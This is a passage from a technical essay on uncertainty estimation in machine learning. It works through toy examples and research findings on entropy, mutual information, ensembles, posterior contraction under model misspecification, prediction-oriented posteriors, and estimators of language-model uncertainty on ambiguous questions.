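In the two-input example, the training inputs all lie in the direction (1, 1), where the thermometers agree, and none lie in the direction (1, −1), where they differ. Each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and σ stays at 0.001.

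The input (1, 0) lies halfway between the two directions, so half of its squared length falls in each. The covered half contributes almost nothing to the variance and the uncovered half contributes ½ × 1, so the standard deviation of the averaged prediction is √0.5, or about 0.71. The mean is still 0.5 and the truth is 1, but the error is now only 0.71 standard deviations, compared with 500 for the single model. The log loss at (1, 0) drops from about 125,000 nats to 0.82. The entropy is 1.07 nats at (1, 0) and about −5.47 at (1, 1), a difference large enough to notice.

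The spread also grows with the gap between the thermometers. When the gap is much larger than σ, the standard deviation is about 0.71 times the gap and the error is half the gap, so the error is about 0.71 standard deviations.

This good result depends on the prior. If the modeller had chosen a prior standard deviation of 0.01 for each weight, the data would still have moved the mean to (½, ½), but the standard deviation at (1, 0) would have been about 0.007 and the error about 70 standard deviations. The training data can't correct this choice because they contain no information about the difference between the weights.

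In the curve example the data cover both directions, the intercept and the slope. With n training points spread evenly over [0, 1] and a flat prior (Λ = 0), the formula for the variance becomes

σ² [1 + 1/n + 12(x − ½)²/n].

For n = 100 and x = 3, the bracket is 1 + 0.01 + 0.75 = 1.76. The standard deviation is therefore 0.001 × √1.76 = 0.00133, and the line's error of 6.17 is about 4,650 standard deviations. With the single line, the error was about 6,170 standard deviations, so averaging reduces this figure by a quarter. The lines in the posterior predict 2.833 at x = 3, give or take 0.0009, and no line with appreciable probability predicts a value near 9.

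The mutual information at x = 3 is ½ ln(1.76), or 0.28 nats, regardless of σ. A modeller who noticed the poor fit and estimated σ from the residuals would get about 0.075. This would sharply reduce the prediction's error, to about 62 standard deviations, but leave the mutual information at 0.28 nats. The pairwise measure of Schweighofer and colleagues is xᵀΣx/σ² here, which is 0.76 nats and also does not depend on σ. In the two-input example it is 500,000 nats.

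| Truth | Input | Entropy of the average (nats) | Mutual information (nats) | Error of the single model (s.d.) | Error of the average (s.d.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = x₁ | (1, 1) | −5.47 | 0.015 | 0 | 0 |
| y = x₁ | (1, 0) | 1.07 | 6.56 | 500 | 0.71 |
| y = x² | x = 0.5 | −5.48 | 0.005 | 83 | 83 |
| y = x² | x = 3 | −5.21 | 0.28 | about 6,170 | about 4,650 |

At x = 3, the mutual information is higher than the total entropy, which is possible only because differential entropy can be negative. If we round the outputs to the nearest 0.1, the mutual information can no longer exceed the total entropy. The entropy of the rounded outputs is practically zero, so the mutual information, which had shown 0.28 nats of disagreement, falls to practically zero too.

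The row for x = 0.5 is perhaps more worrying. The prediction there is 83 standard deviations from the truth, even though the input is in the middle of the data and the plausible lines agree almost perfectly. At x = 3, the mutual information does rise a little, and a modeller might at least notice that the input lies far outside the training range.

### Ensembles as an approximate average

With large neural networks, researchers usually approximate the exact average with an ensemble of copies trained from different random starting weights. The entropy of the copies' averaged prediction estimates the total uncertainty, and their disagreement estimates the mutual information. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, note that the compute needed for training usually limits such ensembles to five to ten members, so they are likely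 to miss plausible but less common models. Linander and colleagues report that ensembles often match very compute-intensive simulations of the true posterior more closely than more sophisticated approximations do.

In the two-input example, an ensemble can match the exact answer because gradient descent doesn't change the difference between the two weights. If the starting weights are drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the trained members' predictions at (1, 0) scatter around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.71, the same as under the Bayesian posterior. If all the members start from zero, they end with the same weights. The ensemble's disagreement therefore comes from the random starting weights, which act as the prior.

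In the curve example, random starts do not make the ensemble members differ. Least squares has a single best line, so every member trained on the full data converges to y = x − 1/6, and the mutual information is zero instead of 0.28 nats.

Agreement among the members can also hide noise. In the blog post *Neural uncertainty estimation review article (for alignment)*, Steiner imagines a coin that lands heads 51% of the time and an ensemble of networks trained to bet on it. Every member bets on heads, which is the better bet, so the ensemble's spread is zero even though the outcome is almost as uncertain as it can be. The spread measures doubt about which bet to place, and there is none. The entropy shows up only if each member outputs a probability. All of them would then output 51% for heads, with an average entropy of 0.693 nats and a mutual information of zero.

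Steiner tentatively ranks ensembles as the best method, though most methods performed similarly in the larger comparisons. He adds that the choice of architecture strongly affects how a network generalises, so methods that keep the architecture fixed look overconfident. Schweighofer and colleagues' experiments fit this concern. They scored ordinary photographs from ImageNet and a set of images from outside its classes, then measured how often an outside image got the higher score, with 0.5 meaning chance. With an ensemble of different pretrained networks, mutual information scored 0.717 and total entropy 0.703. When the members shared everything except their last layer, mutual information fell to 0.561, below total entropy at 0.600, probably because networks that share most of their weights make most of the same mistakes.

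### Tests of the split on trained classifiers

Wimmer and colleagues examined the split on ensembles of ten networks and on a Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around one trained network's weights and draws ten models from it. They used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

In one experiment, classifiers were trained on 1% to 100% of the available images. With very little data, they performed poorly and should have shown high parameter uncertainty. The mutual information did fall as the data grew, but it was low even at the start, except for the Laplace approximation on MNIST. The average entropy, which is supposed to measure a fixed amount of data noise, started high and fell in three of the four cases, so it evidently included some of the parameter uncertainty.

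In another experiment, Wimmer and colleagues shrank the images to as small as 3 × 3 pixels. The average entropy rose, as it should, while the mutual information stayed very low and almost constant even as accuracy collapsed. This is weaker evidence, despite looking more dramatic, because shrinking an image mainly adds data noise, so a good measure of parameter uncertainty needn't rise much. They expected some rise because noisier data make class boundaries harder to learn. The Laplace approximation on MNIST was again the exception.

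Wimmer and colleagues also criticise mutual information on principle. The newcomer, who knows nothing about his coin, has a mutual information of 0.19 nats, only 28% of the maximum. The guesser, who knows that the word has one fixed meaning, reaches the maximum of 0.69, though she arguably knows more. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses, not ignorance. One can reply that it measures what Houlsby and colleagues wanted to know, because the newcomer would learn little about his coin from a single toss, while the guesser would learn everything from a single look at a dictionary. It is therefore a good guide to which label to collect, but not necessarily to how much a model doesn't know.

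A larger benchmark found that the two terms rank images in a similar order. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh compared twelve methods that yield a distribution over predictions, including deep ensembles and Laplace approximations. They applied each method to the same kind of image network, trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet-1k, and repeated every run with five random seeds. For each method, they ranked the test images by average entropy and again by mutual information. The rank correlation between the two lists ranged from 0.78 to 0.99. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.88 for eleven of the twelve methods.

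Some correlation between data noise and model uncertainty is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet and so harder to learn. Mucsányi and colleagues used disagreement among human annotators to estimate that this unavoidable correlation is at most 0.45, although they measured it for a different split from the one based on entropy. On the same images, they found two other estimators, one suited to noise and one to unfamiliar inputs, with a correlation of only 0.15. A much cleaner separation is therefore possible than the one from splitting entropy into average entropy and mutual information. Images with low average entropy usually have low mutual information too, so the split adds little for someone who already has the entropy.

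Linander and colleagues found that whether total entropy or mutual information tracks accuracy better depends on the network. They trained ensembles on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs and tested the ensembles on images with varying amounts of added speckle. For a simple fully connected network, accuracy followed total entropy. For a convolutional network, the two quantities were about equally informative. For an attention-based network, accuracy rose as mutual information fell, and total entropy gave no further information about accuracy once mutual information was known.

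### Does mutual information predict how much more data would help?

Mutual information is also commonly interpreted as the amount by which predictive entropy would fall if the model received unlimited further data. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* shows that it is only an estimate of that fall, and often a poor one. The experiments used two very simple models, one for discrete and one for continuous data, which allow exact Bayesian updating and can represent the true data distribution. They compared the mutual information after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 observations with the actual fall in entropy under unlimited data, over 50 random seeds. The errors were large for small samples and shrank as the data grew. Mutual information depends on the model's predictions of future data, which are poor when it has few observations.

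For example, after the newcomer's coin lands heads three times, his predictive entropy is 0.50 nats and the mutual information is 0.08, so he should expect the entropy to fall to about 0.42. If the coin is fair, further tosses will instead raise it to 0.69. He could not have predicted this rise from the mutual information, which is never negative.

Even so, Bickford Smith and colleagues report in the same paper that choosing training data by mutual information works better than choosing by total entropy, even when total entropy is the better estimate of the long-run fall. They suggest this is because mutual information more accurately estimates how much the next observation will narrow down the parameters. This matters because active learning usually optimizes only a step or so ahead.

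In the two-input example, the mutual information at (1, 0) is 6.56 nats. More readings from thermometers that agree would not change it, but a single reading at (1, 0) would cut it to about 0.35 nats.

In the curve example, by contrast, the mutual information exactly matches the fall in entropy, at 0.28 nats. As more and more points arrive from the interval [0, 1], the entropy at x = 3 falls from −5.21 nats to −5.49, while the prediction stays at 2.83.

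## Why does more data make a misspecified model more certain?

With 100 training points, the plausible lines in the curve example disagreed at x = 3 by only 0.28 nats, and more data removes even that disagreement. Bayes' rule compares the models in a class with each other, so as data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the model that fits best, even if it fits very badly. This narrowing is called posterior contraction.

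### How the posterior settles on the least-bad line

Over the interval [0, 1], a line's average squared error is the best line's error, 1/180, plus the average squared distance between the two lines. If σ is 0.001, a line that runs 0.001 above the best one everywhere has a log loss half a nat higher per training point. If the prior favours neither line, the best one is about 150 times as probable as the other after 10 points and about 5 × 10²¹ times as probable after 100.

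The misfit of 1/180 adds about 2,800 nats per point to the loss of both lines. It cancels when we compare them, so it does not slow the narrowing of the posterior.

Here is what happens at x = 3 as the training set grows, with σ fixed at 0.001 and a flat prior:

| Training points | Spread of the plausible lines (s.d.) | Entropy (nats) | Error | Error (s.d. of the prediction) | Log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
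| 100 | 0.00087 | −5.21 | 6.17 | about 4,650 | about 11 million |
| 1,000 | 0.00028 | −5.45 | 6.17 | about 5,940 | about 18 million |
| 10,000 | 0.00009 | −5.49 | 6.17 | about 6,140 | about 19 million |

The error does not change, but the log loss nearly doubles because the prediction loses the slight extra width that came from disagreement between the lines.

The same thing happens in many models other than straight lines. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews the theory, which dates back to Berk (1966). Under standard regularity conditions, the posterior of a misspecified model approaches a Gaussian centred on the parameters whose predictive distribution has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true one. More data reduces the influence of a bad prior but generally does not correct a bad model class.

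Jewson adds that the width of this Gaussian is also wrong, even as a measure of how well the data determine the best parameters. When the model is misspecified, the posterior's spread doesn't match how much the fit would vary between data sets, as it does for a correct model. If we drew the 100 inputs of the curve example at random, the fitted slope would vary between data sets with a standard deviation of about 0.032. Its posterior standard deviation is about 0.00035, roughly ninety times too small.

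Contraction does not require low noise, but low noise changes how much harm it does. White, Bandy and Portone (2025), in *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties*, fitted a straight line to readings of a sine wave with a noise standard deviation of 0.4. As the number of readings rose from 15 to 50 and then 250, the 95% band for the line narrowed and missed more of the wave.

### Why the cost grows as the noise shrinks

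*Parameter uncertainties for imperfect surrogate models in the low-noise regime* (Swinburne and Perez, 2024) studies this problem in surrogate models, which are fast approximations to slow simulations. Its main example is the interatomic potential, a formula that estimates the energy of a group of atoms from their positions. Physicists fit it to quantum-mechanical calculations that are too slow to run for every arrangement they want to study.

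Such problems share three features. The simulation is nearly deterministic, so running it again on the same input gives almost the same output. The surrogate is misspecified, because no setting of its parameters matches every training output. And there are many more training points than parameters, so the usual Bayesian estimate of parameter uncertainty is close to zero. The curve example with 10,000 points has all three features.

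Write ε for the standard deviation of the noise. Once the posterior has contracted onto the best parameters, the average extra log loss is

(mean squared error of the best model)/(2ε²).

This is the extra loss from a misplaced Gaussian, as in the curve example, averaged over the training inputs. The model class fixes the numerator, so this loss grows as 1/ε².

Bayesian inference ends up with this loss because it averages in a different order from the one that matters for prediction. Let π be a distribution over the parameters θ. Apart from a term that keeps π close to the prior, the standard posterior minimises the average loss of the individual models,

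−∫ ln p(y | x, θ) π(θ) dθ,

averaged over the data. Any weight on a model other than the best one raises this average, so with enough data all the weight goes to the best model. But the loss of the averaged prediction is

−ln ∫ p(y | x, θ) π(θ) dθ,

with the logarithm outside the integral. It is never larger than the first quantity, and it can be far smaller if several models each fit different parts of the data.

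Suppose we fit a single constant to two outputs, 0 and 0.2, with ε = 0.001. The best constant is 0.1. It misses each output by 100 standard deviations, so its log loss exceeds a perfect model's by 5,000 nats per point. The constants 0 and 0.2 each fit one output exactly but miss the other by 200 standard deviations, so their excess averages 10,000 nats per point. A posterior therefore concentrates on 0.1, even though an equal mixture of 0 and 0.2 has an excess of only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, at either point.

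Swinburne and Perez generalise this into a condition. For each training point, they define a pointwise optimal parameter set, which contains all parameters that fit that point exactly. If a distribution over parameters has practically no mass in one of these sets, its models miss that point, and the loss there grows as 1/ε². A usable distribution must therefore put some mass in every set. Under misspecification, no single parameter vector belongs to all the sets, so the distribution has to stay spread out however much data there is.

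### A distribution that covers every training point

To build such a distribution, Swinburne and Perez take each training point in turn and find the parameters that fit it exactly while fitting the rest of the data as well as possible. For a linear model there is a formula. Let F be the vector of features at the point (here 1 and x), A the inverse of the average of FFᵀ over the training data, θ* the ordinary least-squares fit and r its residual at the point. The new fit is

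θ* + (r/h) A F, with h = FᵀAF.

The number h is the point's leverage, which is high for points with unusual inputs. The matrix A is the same for every point, so each new fit takes only a few vector multiplications. Swinburne and Perez report that training takes about twice as long as ordinary Bayesian regression.

In the curve example, the line that passes through the training point (0, 0) and stays as close as possible to the other training points is y = 0.75x. The corresponding lines for (0.5, 0.25) and (1, 1) are y = x − 0.25 and y = 1.25x − 0.25.

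Together, these fits give good outer bounds on the errors but underestimate their typical size. Swinburne and Perez therefore take the smallest box that contains all the fits, with its sides along the main directions in which the fits vary, and treat every point in the box as equally likely.

For the curve, we can describe each line by its height at x = 0.5 and its slope. The box then covers slopes from 0.75 to 1.25 and heights from 0.25 to 0.375, which is also the range of predictions at x = 0.5. The true value is exactly at the lower end of that range. The average log loss at this input is about −1.1 nats, compared with about 3,470 for the single line. The entropy is −2.08 nats instead of −5.49, and no amount of further data would change it.

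At x = 3, the entropy rises to 0.27 nats, which a modeller would notice. But the predictions range only from 2.1 to 3.5, and the true value is 9. Swinburne and Perez acknowledge this limit. Their theory assumes that the model isn't used far outside its training data. They found that the method usually overestimates the uncertainty where data are sparse, but they still recommend a separate check for unusual inputs.

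In their simplest test, which resembles the curve example, they fitted a three-parameter quadratic to 100 noiseless points on a sine wave. The band from Bayesian regression was too narrow even at three standard deviations. The range of predictions from the pointwise fits enclosed the errors well, as did the slightly wider range from the box. They also tried to minimise the loss of the averaged prediction directly, but the calculation became unstable as the assumed noise fell.

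The largest test used a potential for tungsten with 1,596 parameters. The data were nearly 168,000 energies and force components from quantum-mechanical calculations on 10,000 arrangements of 2 to 32 atoms. Swinburne and Perez held back 10,000 of these values for testing. The share of test values outside the box's range of predictions fell from 2% to 0.2% as the number of training points per parameter rose from 0.06 to 33. A very wide box would also contain nearly all the test values, so they compared the average size of the errors the box implied with that of the actual errors, and found the estimate 23% too high. For an alloy of four metals, the box slightly underestimated the frequency of the largest errors.

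*Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025) extends the method to a large neural-network potential, MACE-MPA-0, by fitting a linear correction on top of the network. Simmons, Swinburne and colleagues (2026) note in *Physics Informed Priors for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials with Uncertainty Quantification* that the estimates can be too cautious and that the box can contain physically impossible models. They add constraints to exclude these models.

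*Jackknife-conformal uncertainty for linear ACE potentials* (Kermode, 2026) compares the box with Kermode's own method on silicon. The two performed similarly on material properties such as elastic constants. For the forces on single atoms, however, regions from the box that should have contained 90% of the true values contained 95% in one case and 84% in another. Covering every training point prevents enormous losses, but it doesn't guarantee that the regions contain the stated percentage of true values.

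### When the model's error passes for data noise

Swinburne and Perez treat the noise as a known property of the simulation. Many modellers instead estimate it from the residuals, and so count the model's error as data noise in their uncertainty estimate.

In the curve example, the misfit changes neither part of the entropy split when σ is fixed at its true value of 0.001. Estimating σ from the residuals gives about 0.075. This raises the average entropy from −5.49 to −1.18 nats but leaves the mutual information at 0.28 nats with 100 points and 0.004 with 10,000. Repeated readings at the same input would still agree to within about 0.001, and adding an x² term would remove the error, but someone reading the split would conclude that the measurements are noisy and that almost nothing remains to be learned.

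With the larger σ, the model looks sound on the training data because its average log loss there equals its entropy, −1.18 nats. But the error at any given input is always the same. The line is 2.2 standard deviations too low at both ends of the interval and 1.1 too high in the middle. At x = 3, the prediction is off by 62 standard deviations with 100 training points and by 82 with 10,000.

Neural networks can learn a separate noise level for each input, and the same substitution occurs there. A common design outputs a mean m and a variance v for each input x, and trains both by minimising

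(y − m)²/(2v) + ½ ln v.

For a given m, the best v is the average squared distance between y and m. If the true mean is f(x) and the true noise variance is s², that average is

(f(x) − m)² + s².

The learned "noise" therefore contains the squared error of the mean, and nothing in the output separates the two parts.

In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) show this with an artificial data set. The true function is a sine wave that oscillates faster towards the left of the interval. The noise has a standard deviation of x², so the hardest part of the function has almost no noise. They trained an ensemble of ten networks of this design. On the left, the networks smoothed over the oscillations, and their estimate of the data noise was far too high. The networks also agreed with each other, so the estimate of model uncertainty was low where the predictions were worst.

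These networks are flexible enough to represent the function. Jiménez and colleagues attribute the error to limited data and to regularisation, which keeps the fit smooth.

Jiménez and colleagues repeated the experiment with 50, 100 and 500 training points. The ensemble's disagreement shrank as the data grew, while in the difficult region the networks' noise estimates still included their own error. The pattern is weaker in averages over the whole interval. Between 100 and 500 points, the ensemble's average bias fell from 0.147 to 0.100 and the variance between its members fell from 0.007 to 0.004. Jiménez and colleagues compare these numbers directly, although bias is a distance and variance is a squared distance. The square roots of the variances give spreads of about 0.08 and 0.06, still well below the bias. By this corrected comparison, the bias exceeded the spread for six of the eight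 methods they tested at 500 points. The other two, both Bayesian neural networks, had spreads several times larger than their bias.

Jiménez and colleagues also point out that the members of such an ensemble all train on the same data, so their disagreement doesn't measure how much the fit would change with a different sample. They recommend treating any estimate of epistemic uncertainty as a lower bound.

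### Enlarging the model

A Bayesian can reply that the calculations above applied the rules of probability correctly but started from a false premise. A prior restricted to straight lines gives every curve a probability of zero, and no amount of data can raise that probability. Someone who thinks the relation might be curved should include curves in the prior.

This works in the curve example. If we add an x² term, keep σ at 0.001 and use the same 100 points, the model predicts 9.00 at x = 3 with a standard deviation of 0.008. Its predictive entropy there is −3.36 nats, higher than the −5.21 of the averaged straight lines. The correct model is less certain than the wrong one because it has an extra coefficient to estimate, and its prediction at x = 3 is very sensitive to that coefficient.

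The modeller rarely knows which term is missing. Jewson agrees that a better model would remove many of the difficulties, but warns that flexible models can require a lot of computation and be hard to interpret, and that even very complex ones may be misspecified.

White and colleagues tried partly expanding a model, using simulated data on a contaminant spreading through groundwater. Their first model left out dispersion, the extra spreading caused by uneven soil. Their second added an approximate term for dispersion, with two unknown parameters. The predictions improved, but the standard posterior was still too narrow because the new term didn't match the true process either.

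Before trusting the posterior, the modeller can also run a posterior predictive check, which simulates new data from the fitted model and compares them with the real data. The straight line with σ = 0.001 would clearly fail, since its residuals are about 75 times too large. Liu, Fisher and colleagues (2026) note in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* that such checks tend to miss problems when they reuse the training data. Correcting for this means refitting the model to many simulated data sets, which can take too much computation. A failed check also gives little guidance on what to change.

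### Changing how the posterior learns

Generalised posteriors keep the model class but change the update rule. The simplest kind raises the likelihood to a power w between 0 and 1, so that each observation counts for less. For a linear model with a flat prior, this multiplies the posterior variance by 1/w, but a fixed w only delays the contraction. In the curve example, setting w = 0.01 widens the spread of the plausible lines at x = 3 from 0.00087 to 0.0087 with 100 points, but with 10,000 points the spread is back to 0.00087.

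Gibbs posteriors replace the log loss with a different loss function, such as one less sensitive to outliers. This may change which parameters are least bad, but the posterior still contracts around them as the data grow.

Prediction-oriented posteriors reverse the usual order by averaging the predictions before taking the logarithm. They minimise the loss of this averaged prediction, plus the usual term that keeps the distribution close to the prior. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) shows that with unlimited data, the resulting distribution contracts to a single point only if the model is well specified. Otherwise, it generally remains spread out and gives the best predictions that any average over the model class can give. Swinburne and Perez's box is an attempt to approximate the same optimum when the noise is nearly zero.

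White and colleagues compared the two approaches by fitting a line to 40 noisy points from curves of increasing steepness. As the fit got worse, the standard posterior's predictions hardly widened, while those of the prediction-oriented posterior widened enough to cover the data. On the groundwater problem without the dispersion term, the prediction-oriented posterior also gave less biased estimates of the physical parameters. Its drawback is that, with limited data, it was wider than the standard posterior even when the curves were almost straight and a line was a good model.

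The prediction-oriented loss is also harder to compute. The likelihood is close to zero for most parameters and very large for a few, so a random sample of parameters gives an unreliable estimate of the average likelihood. In White and colleagues' line-fitting problem, estimates of the prediction-oriented loss from 100 samples were off by as much as 600%, compared with at most about 20% for the standard loss. A reliable estimate took 10,000 samples, each of which would require a full simulation in many scientific applications. Lower noise concentrates the likelihood on fewer parameters, which should make the estimates even less reliable. *Markov chain Monte Carlo for predictively oriented posteriors* (McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues, 2026) derives an approximation whose density can be calculated at any parameter value, which makes it possible to use standard sampling methods.

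Liu and colleagues use the difference between the two posteriors to test for misspecification. With enough data, the two should make nearly the same predictions if the model is right, and different ones if it is wrong. To decide how large a difference suggests misspecification, they simulate data sets from the fitted model and measure the difference on each. The test detected misspecified models in small regression problems. Detection was easier with larger samples and harder with more parameters.

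They also tried a visual version on simulated seismic data, reconstructing the speed of waves underground from 256 travel times between 16 sensors. With the correct sensor positions, the two posteriors looked almost identical. When the model assumed wrong positions, the standard posterior was overconfident near the sensors, and the prediction-oriented one was less so. But the standard posterior was the wider of the two in the centre of the region, so a narrow standard posterior isn't a reliable sign of where the model fails. Computing both posteriors took about twice as long as computing the standard one alone.

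None of these changes to the update would correct the prediction at x = 3 in the curve example. Of all the lines that pass through the true value there, the one that best fits the training points has a root-mean-square error of 0.71 on them, compared with 0.075 for the least-squares line. A prediction-oriented posterior should give such a line negligible weight, because it fits all the training points worse than other available lines do.

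## Is low noise not the case in which entropy works best?

There is a good argument that entropy should work best when noise is low. Suppose every question has one right answer and every plausible model is certain of its own answer. Each model's prediction then has zero entropy, so all the entropy of their averaged prediction comes from disagreement and equals the mutual information. High entropy would therefore mean that the models disagree, with no need to consider randomness in the outcome.

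The two-input example supports this. If we round the outputs to the nearest 0.1, the averaged prediction at (1, 0), where the thermometers differ, has an entropy of about 3.4 nats, almost all of it from disagreement among the predictions being averaged. At (1, 1), where the thermometers agree, the entropy is almost zero and the prediction is right.

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) argues in Observation 5.1 that if we already know either data noise or model uncertainty is low for an input, entropy is a good measure of the other. The paper uses this to explain why entropy had beaten mutual information at detecting unfamiliar images in earlier tests, even though mutual information seems better suited to the task. Standard image datasets contain few ambiguous images, so data noise adds little to the entropy.

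In their own tests, the two measures performed similarly. They trained ensembles of five networks on CIFAR-10 and compared scores for ordinary test images with scores for images from other datasets. Images of house numbers scored higher than the test images 97.7% of the time with total entropy and 97.2% of the time with mutual information. With Tiny ImageNet, mutual information was slightly ahead, at 90.9% against 90.1%.

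### Mixing in ambiguous digits

Mukhoti and colleagues studied noisier data by making Dirty-MNIST, which adds digits with several plausible labels to the usual handwritten ones. A single network trained on it correctly gave low entropy for clear digits and high entropy for ambiguous ones. But its entropy for pictures of clothing, which were not in its training data, ranged from low to high, so no entropy threshold separated the clothing from the digits.

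They also used networks to choose which digits to have labelled, starting from 20 and adding five at a time up to 300. When the pool held only ordinary digits, choosing by a single network's entropy took 245 labels to reach 90% accuracy. With an ensemble of three networks, choosing by total entropy took 185 labels and by mutual information 155. Then they filled the pool with 1,000 ordinary digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. Choosing by a single network's entropy never got past about 50% accuracy, while a method based on feature density reached 70% with 240 labels. The ensemble's total entropy also did worse than its mutual information, because it kept selecting ambiguous digits.

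The result for the clean pool also fits the argument poorly. Ordinary digits have very little noise, yet choosing by mutual information still took 30 fewer labels than choosing by total entropy. This is probably because individual networks trained on a few dozen digits make uncertain predictions even for clear ones. The argument requires each model's predictions to have zero entropy, which is a stronger condition than the low data noise that Observation 5.1 assumes.

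### What one right answer guarantees

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the argument as theorems about language models. It groups a model's answers by meaning, so "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" count as one answer, and treats question answering as classification over these groups. It defines epistemic uncertainty as the discrepancy term in the log loss, which compares the model's distribution q with the true distribution of answers p. If only one answer is right, the discrepancy equals the log loss on that answer.

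The theorem about high entropy rests on a simple fact. The right answer can't have a higher probability than the model's favourite answer, so the log loss is at least

−ln (largest probability in q).

High entropy limits how large that probability can be. With two possible answers, an entropy of 0.50 nats means that the most likely answer has a probability of at most 80%, so the loss is at least 0.22 nats. This limit weakens as the number of possible answers grows, because many unlikely answers can together account for most of the entropy. With 1,000 possible answers, a model can have an entropy of 0.50 nats while assigning a probability of about 95% to the right one, for a loss of only 0.05 nats.

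A model can also be certain to incur a loss without making a mistake. If it assigns 50% probability to the right answer and spreads the rest over many others, its loss is 0.69 nats, but its most probable answer is right.

For low entropy, Tomov and colleagues can prove only a statement about averages. Let δ be the entropy below which we call an answer confident, γ the smallest probability that the favourite can have at that entropy, and L the model's average log loss. Then the share of confident answers that are right is at least

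1 − L / [−ln(1 − γ) × P(H ≤ δ)],

where P(H ≤ δ) is the share of all answers that are confident. For example, a threshold of 0.056 nats means that the favourite has a probability of at least 99%, so each confident mistake costs at least 4.6 nats. If the average loss is 0.2 nats and 80% of answers are confident, at least 94.6% of the confident answers are right. If the average loss is 1 nat, the guarantee drops to 73%.

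This guarantee comes mostly from the average loss, because a model with a small average loss can't have made many mistakes with a loss of 4.6 nats each. But finding the average loss requires checking the model's answers on cases of the same kind, and nobody had done that for the overwatered plant or the separated thermometers.

With two possible answers, the asymmetry looks like this:

| Forecast | Entropy (nats) | Log loss if the favourite is right | Log loss if it is wrong |
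|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 80/20 | 0.500 | 0.223 | 1.609 |
| 99/1 | 0.056 | 0.010 | 4.605 |
| 99.99/0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 9.210 |

High entropy guarantees some loss, while low entropy allows both the smallest and the largest losses in the table.

The same is true of continuous outputs. A Gaussian prediction has its smallest possible loss, equal to its entropy minus half a nat, when the outcome falls exactly on the mean. In the two-input example, the averaged prediction at (1, 0) has an entropy of 1.07 nats, so its loss had to be at least 0.57 (it was 0.82). In the curve example at x = 3, the single line's prediction has an entropy of −5.49 nats, so its loss could have been as low as −5.99, but it was about 19 million.

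### What changes when several answers can be right

When several answers can be right, high entropy no longer guarantees any discrepancy. Tomov and colleagues prove that, for any forecast over K possible answers, the discrepancy is zero if the truth matches the forecast exactly and at least ln K if the only right answer is the one given the lowest probability. Nothing calculated from the forecast alone, including its entropy, can distinguish these cases.

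The second case has no data noise, so assuming zero noise doesn't exclude it. The assumption excludes only a perfect match with a spread-out true distribution, which raises the smallest possible discrepancy from zero to −ln of the largest predicted probability. This new minimum is 0.69 nats for a 50/50 forecast but only 0.01 nats for a 99/1 forecast. We therefore learn a lot about a high-entropy prediction from knowing that the noise is zero, and almost nothing about a low-entropy one.

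Mutual information can't exceed the total entropy, so when one answer is right, high mutual information also guarantees some loss. Neither measure gives this guarantee when several answers are right. Suppose three models are each certain of a different answer, and all three answers are in fact equally likely. The mutual information is as high as it can be, but the averaged prediction is exactly right.

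Tomov and colleagues add that noise is a problem only because we usually don't know how much there is. If we knew that a coin was fair, we would know that a 99/1 forecast was wrong, with a discrepancy of 1.61 nats, and that the forecasts with the lowest entropy were the worst.

### Testing entropy on ambiguous questions

To test this, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with a known distribution of correct answers. They started from MAQA and AmbigQA, two existing datasets of questions with several answers. They used GPT-4.1 mini to rewrite each question so that it asked for exactly one answer, and to pick out a keyword. They then searched about 65 million passages from English Wikipedia for those containing both the keyword and a possible answer, and used another language model, Gemma 3 12B, to filter out passages that didn't actually state the fact. They took each answer's share of the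 remaining passages as its "true" probability.

For example, one question asks for an essential component of the fire triangle. The search found 31 passages for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, so the true distribution has an entropy of 1.1 nats. Tomov and colleagues dropped any question that had an answer with no passages, leaving 468 in the new set MAQA* and 2,553 in AmbigQA*. Counts from two other large text collections gave similar distributions.

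They tested three open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B, each in a base version and an instruction-tuned version, which has had further training to follow requests. For questions with a single answer, they used the trivia collection TriviaQA. They compared seven estimators:

- semantic entropy, from 30 sampled answers per question
- maximum sentence probability, which uses only the probability of the most likely answer
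- SAR, which gives more weight to the words that matter for an answer's meaning
- iterative prompting, which measures how much the model's answer changes when the prompt contains another answer
- a linear probe and a small neural network, both trained to predict the discrepancy from the model's internal activations
- the mutual information of an ensemble made up of the three models

The score is the probability that, of two questions, the one with the higher estimate also has the larger discrepancy. Guessing scores 0.5. The ranges below cover all the models:

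| Estimator | TriviaQA | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Maximum sentence probability | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| SAR | 0.73–0.86 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Linear probe | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Neural-network probe | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
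| Mutual information | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Scores fell steadily as the true distribution became more spread out, and for the most ambiguous questions many estimators ranked the discrepancies in the wrong order. The contrast between the datasets was greater for larger models. As Gemma 3 grew from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, semantic entropy's score rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA*. Tomov and colleagues suggest that a small model often doesn't know any of the right answers, so its high entropy does come from ignorance.

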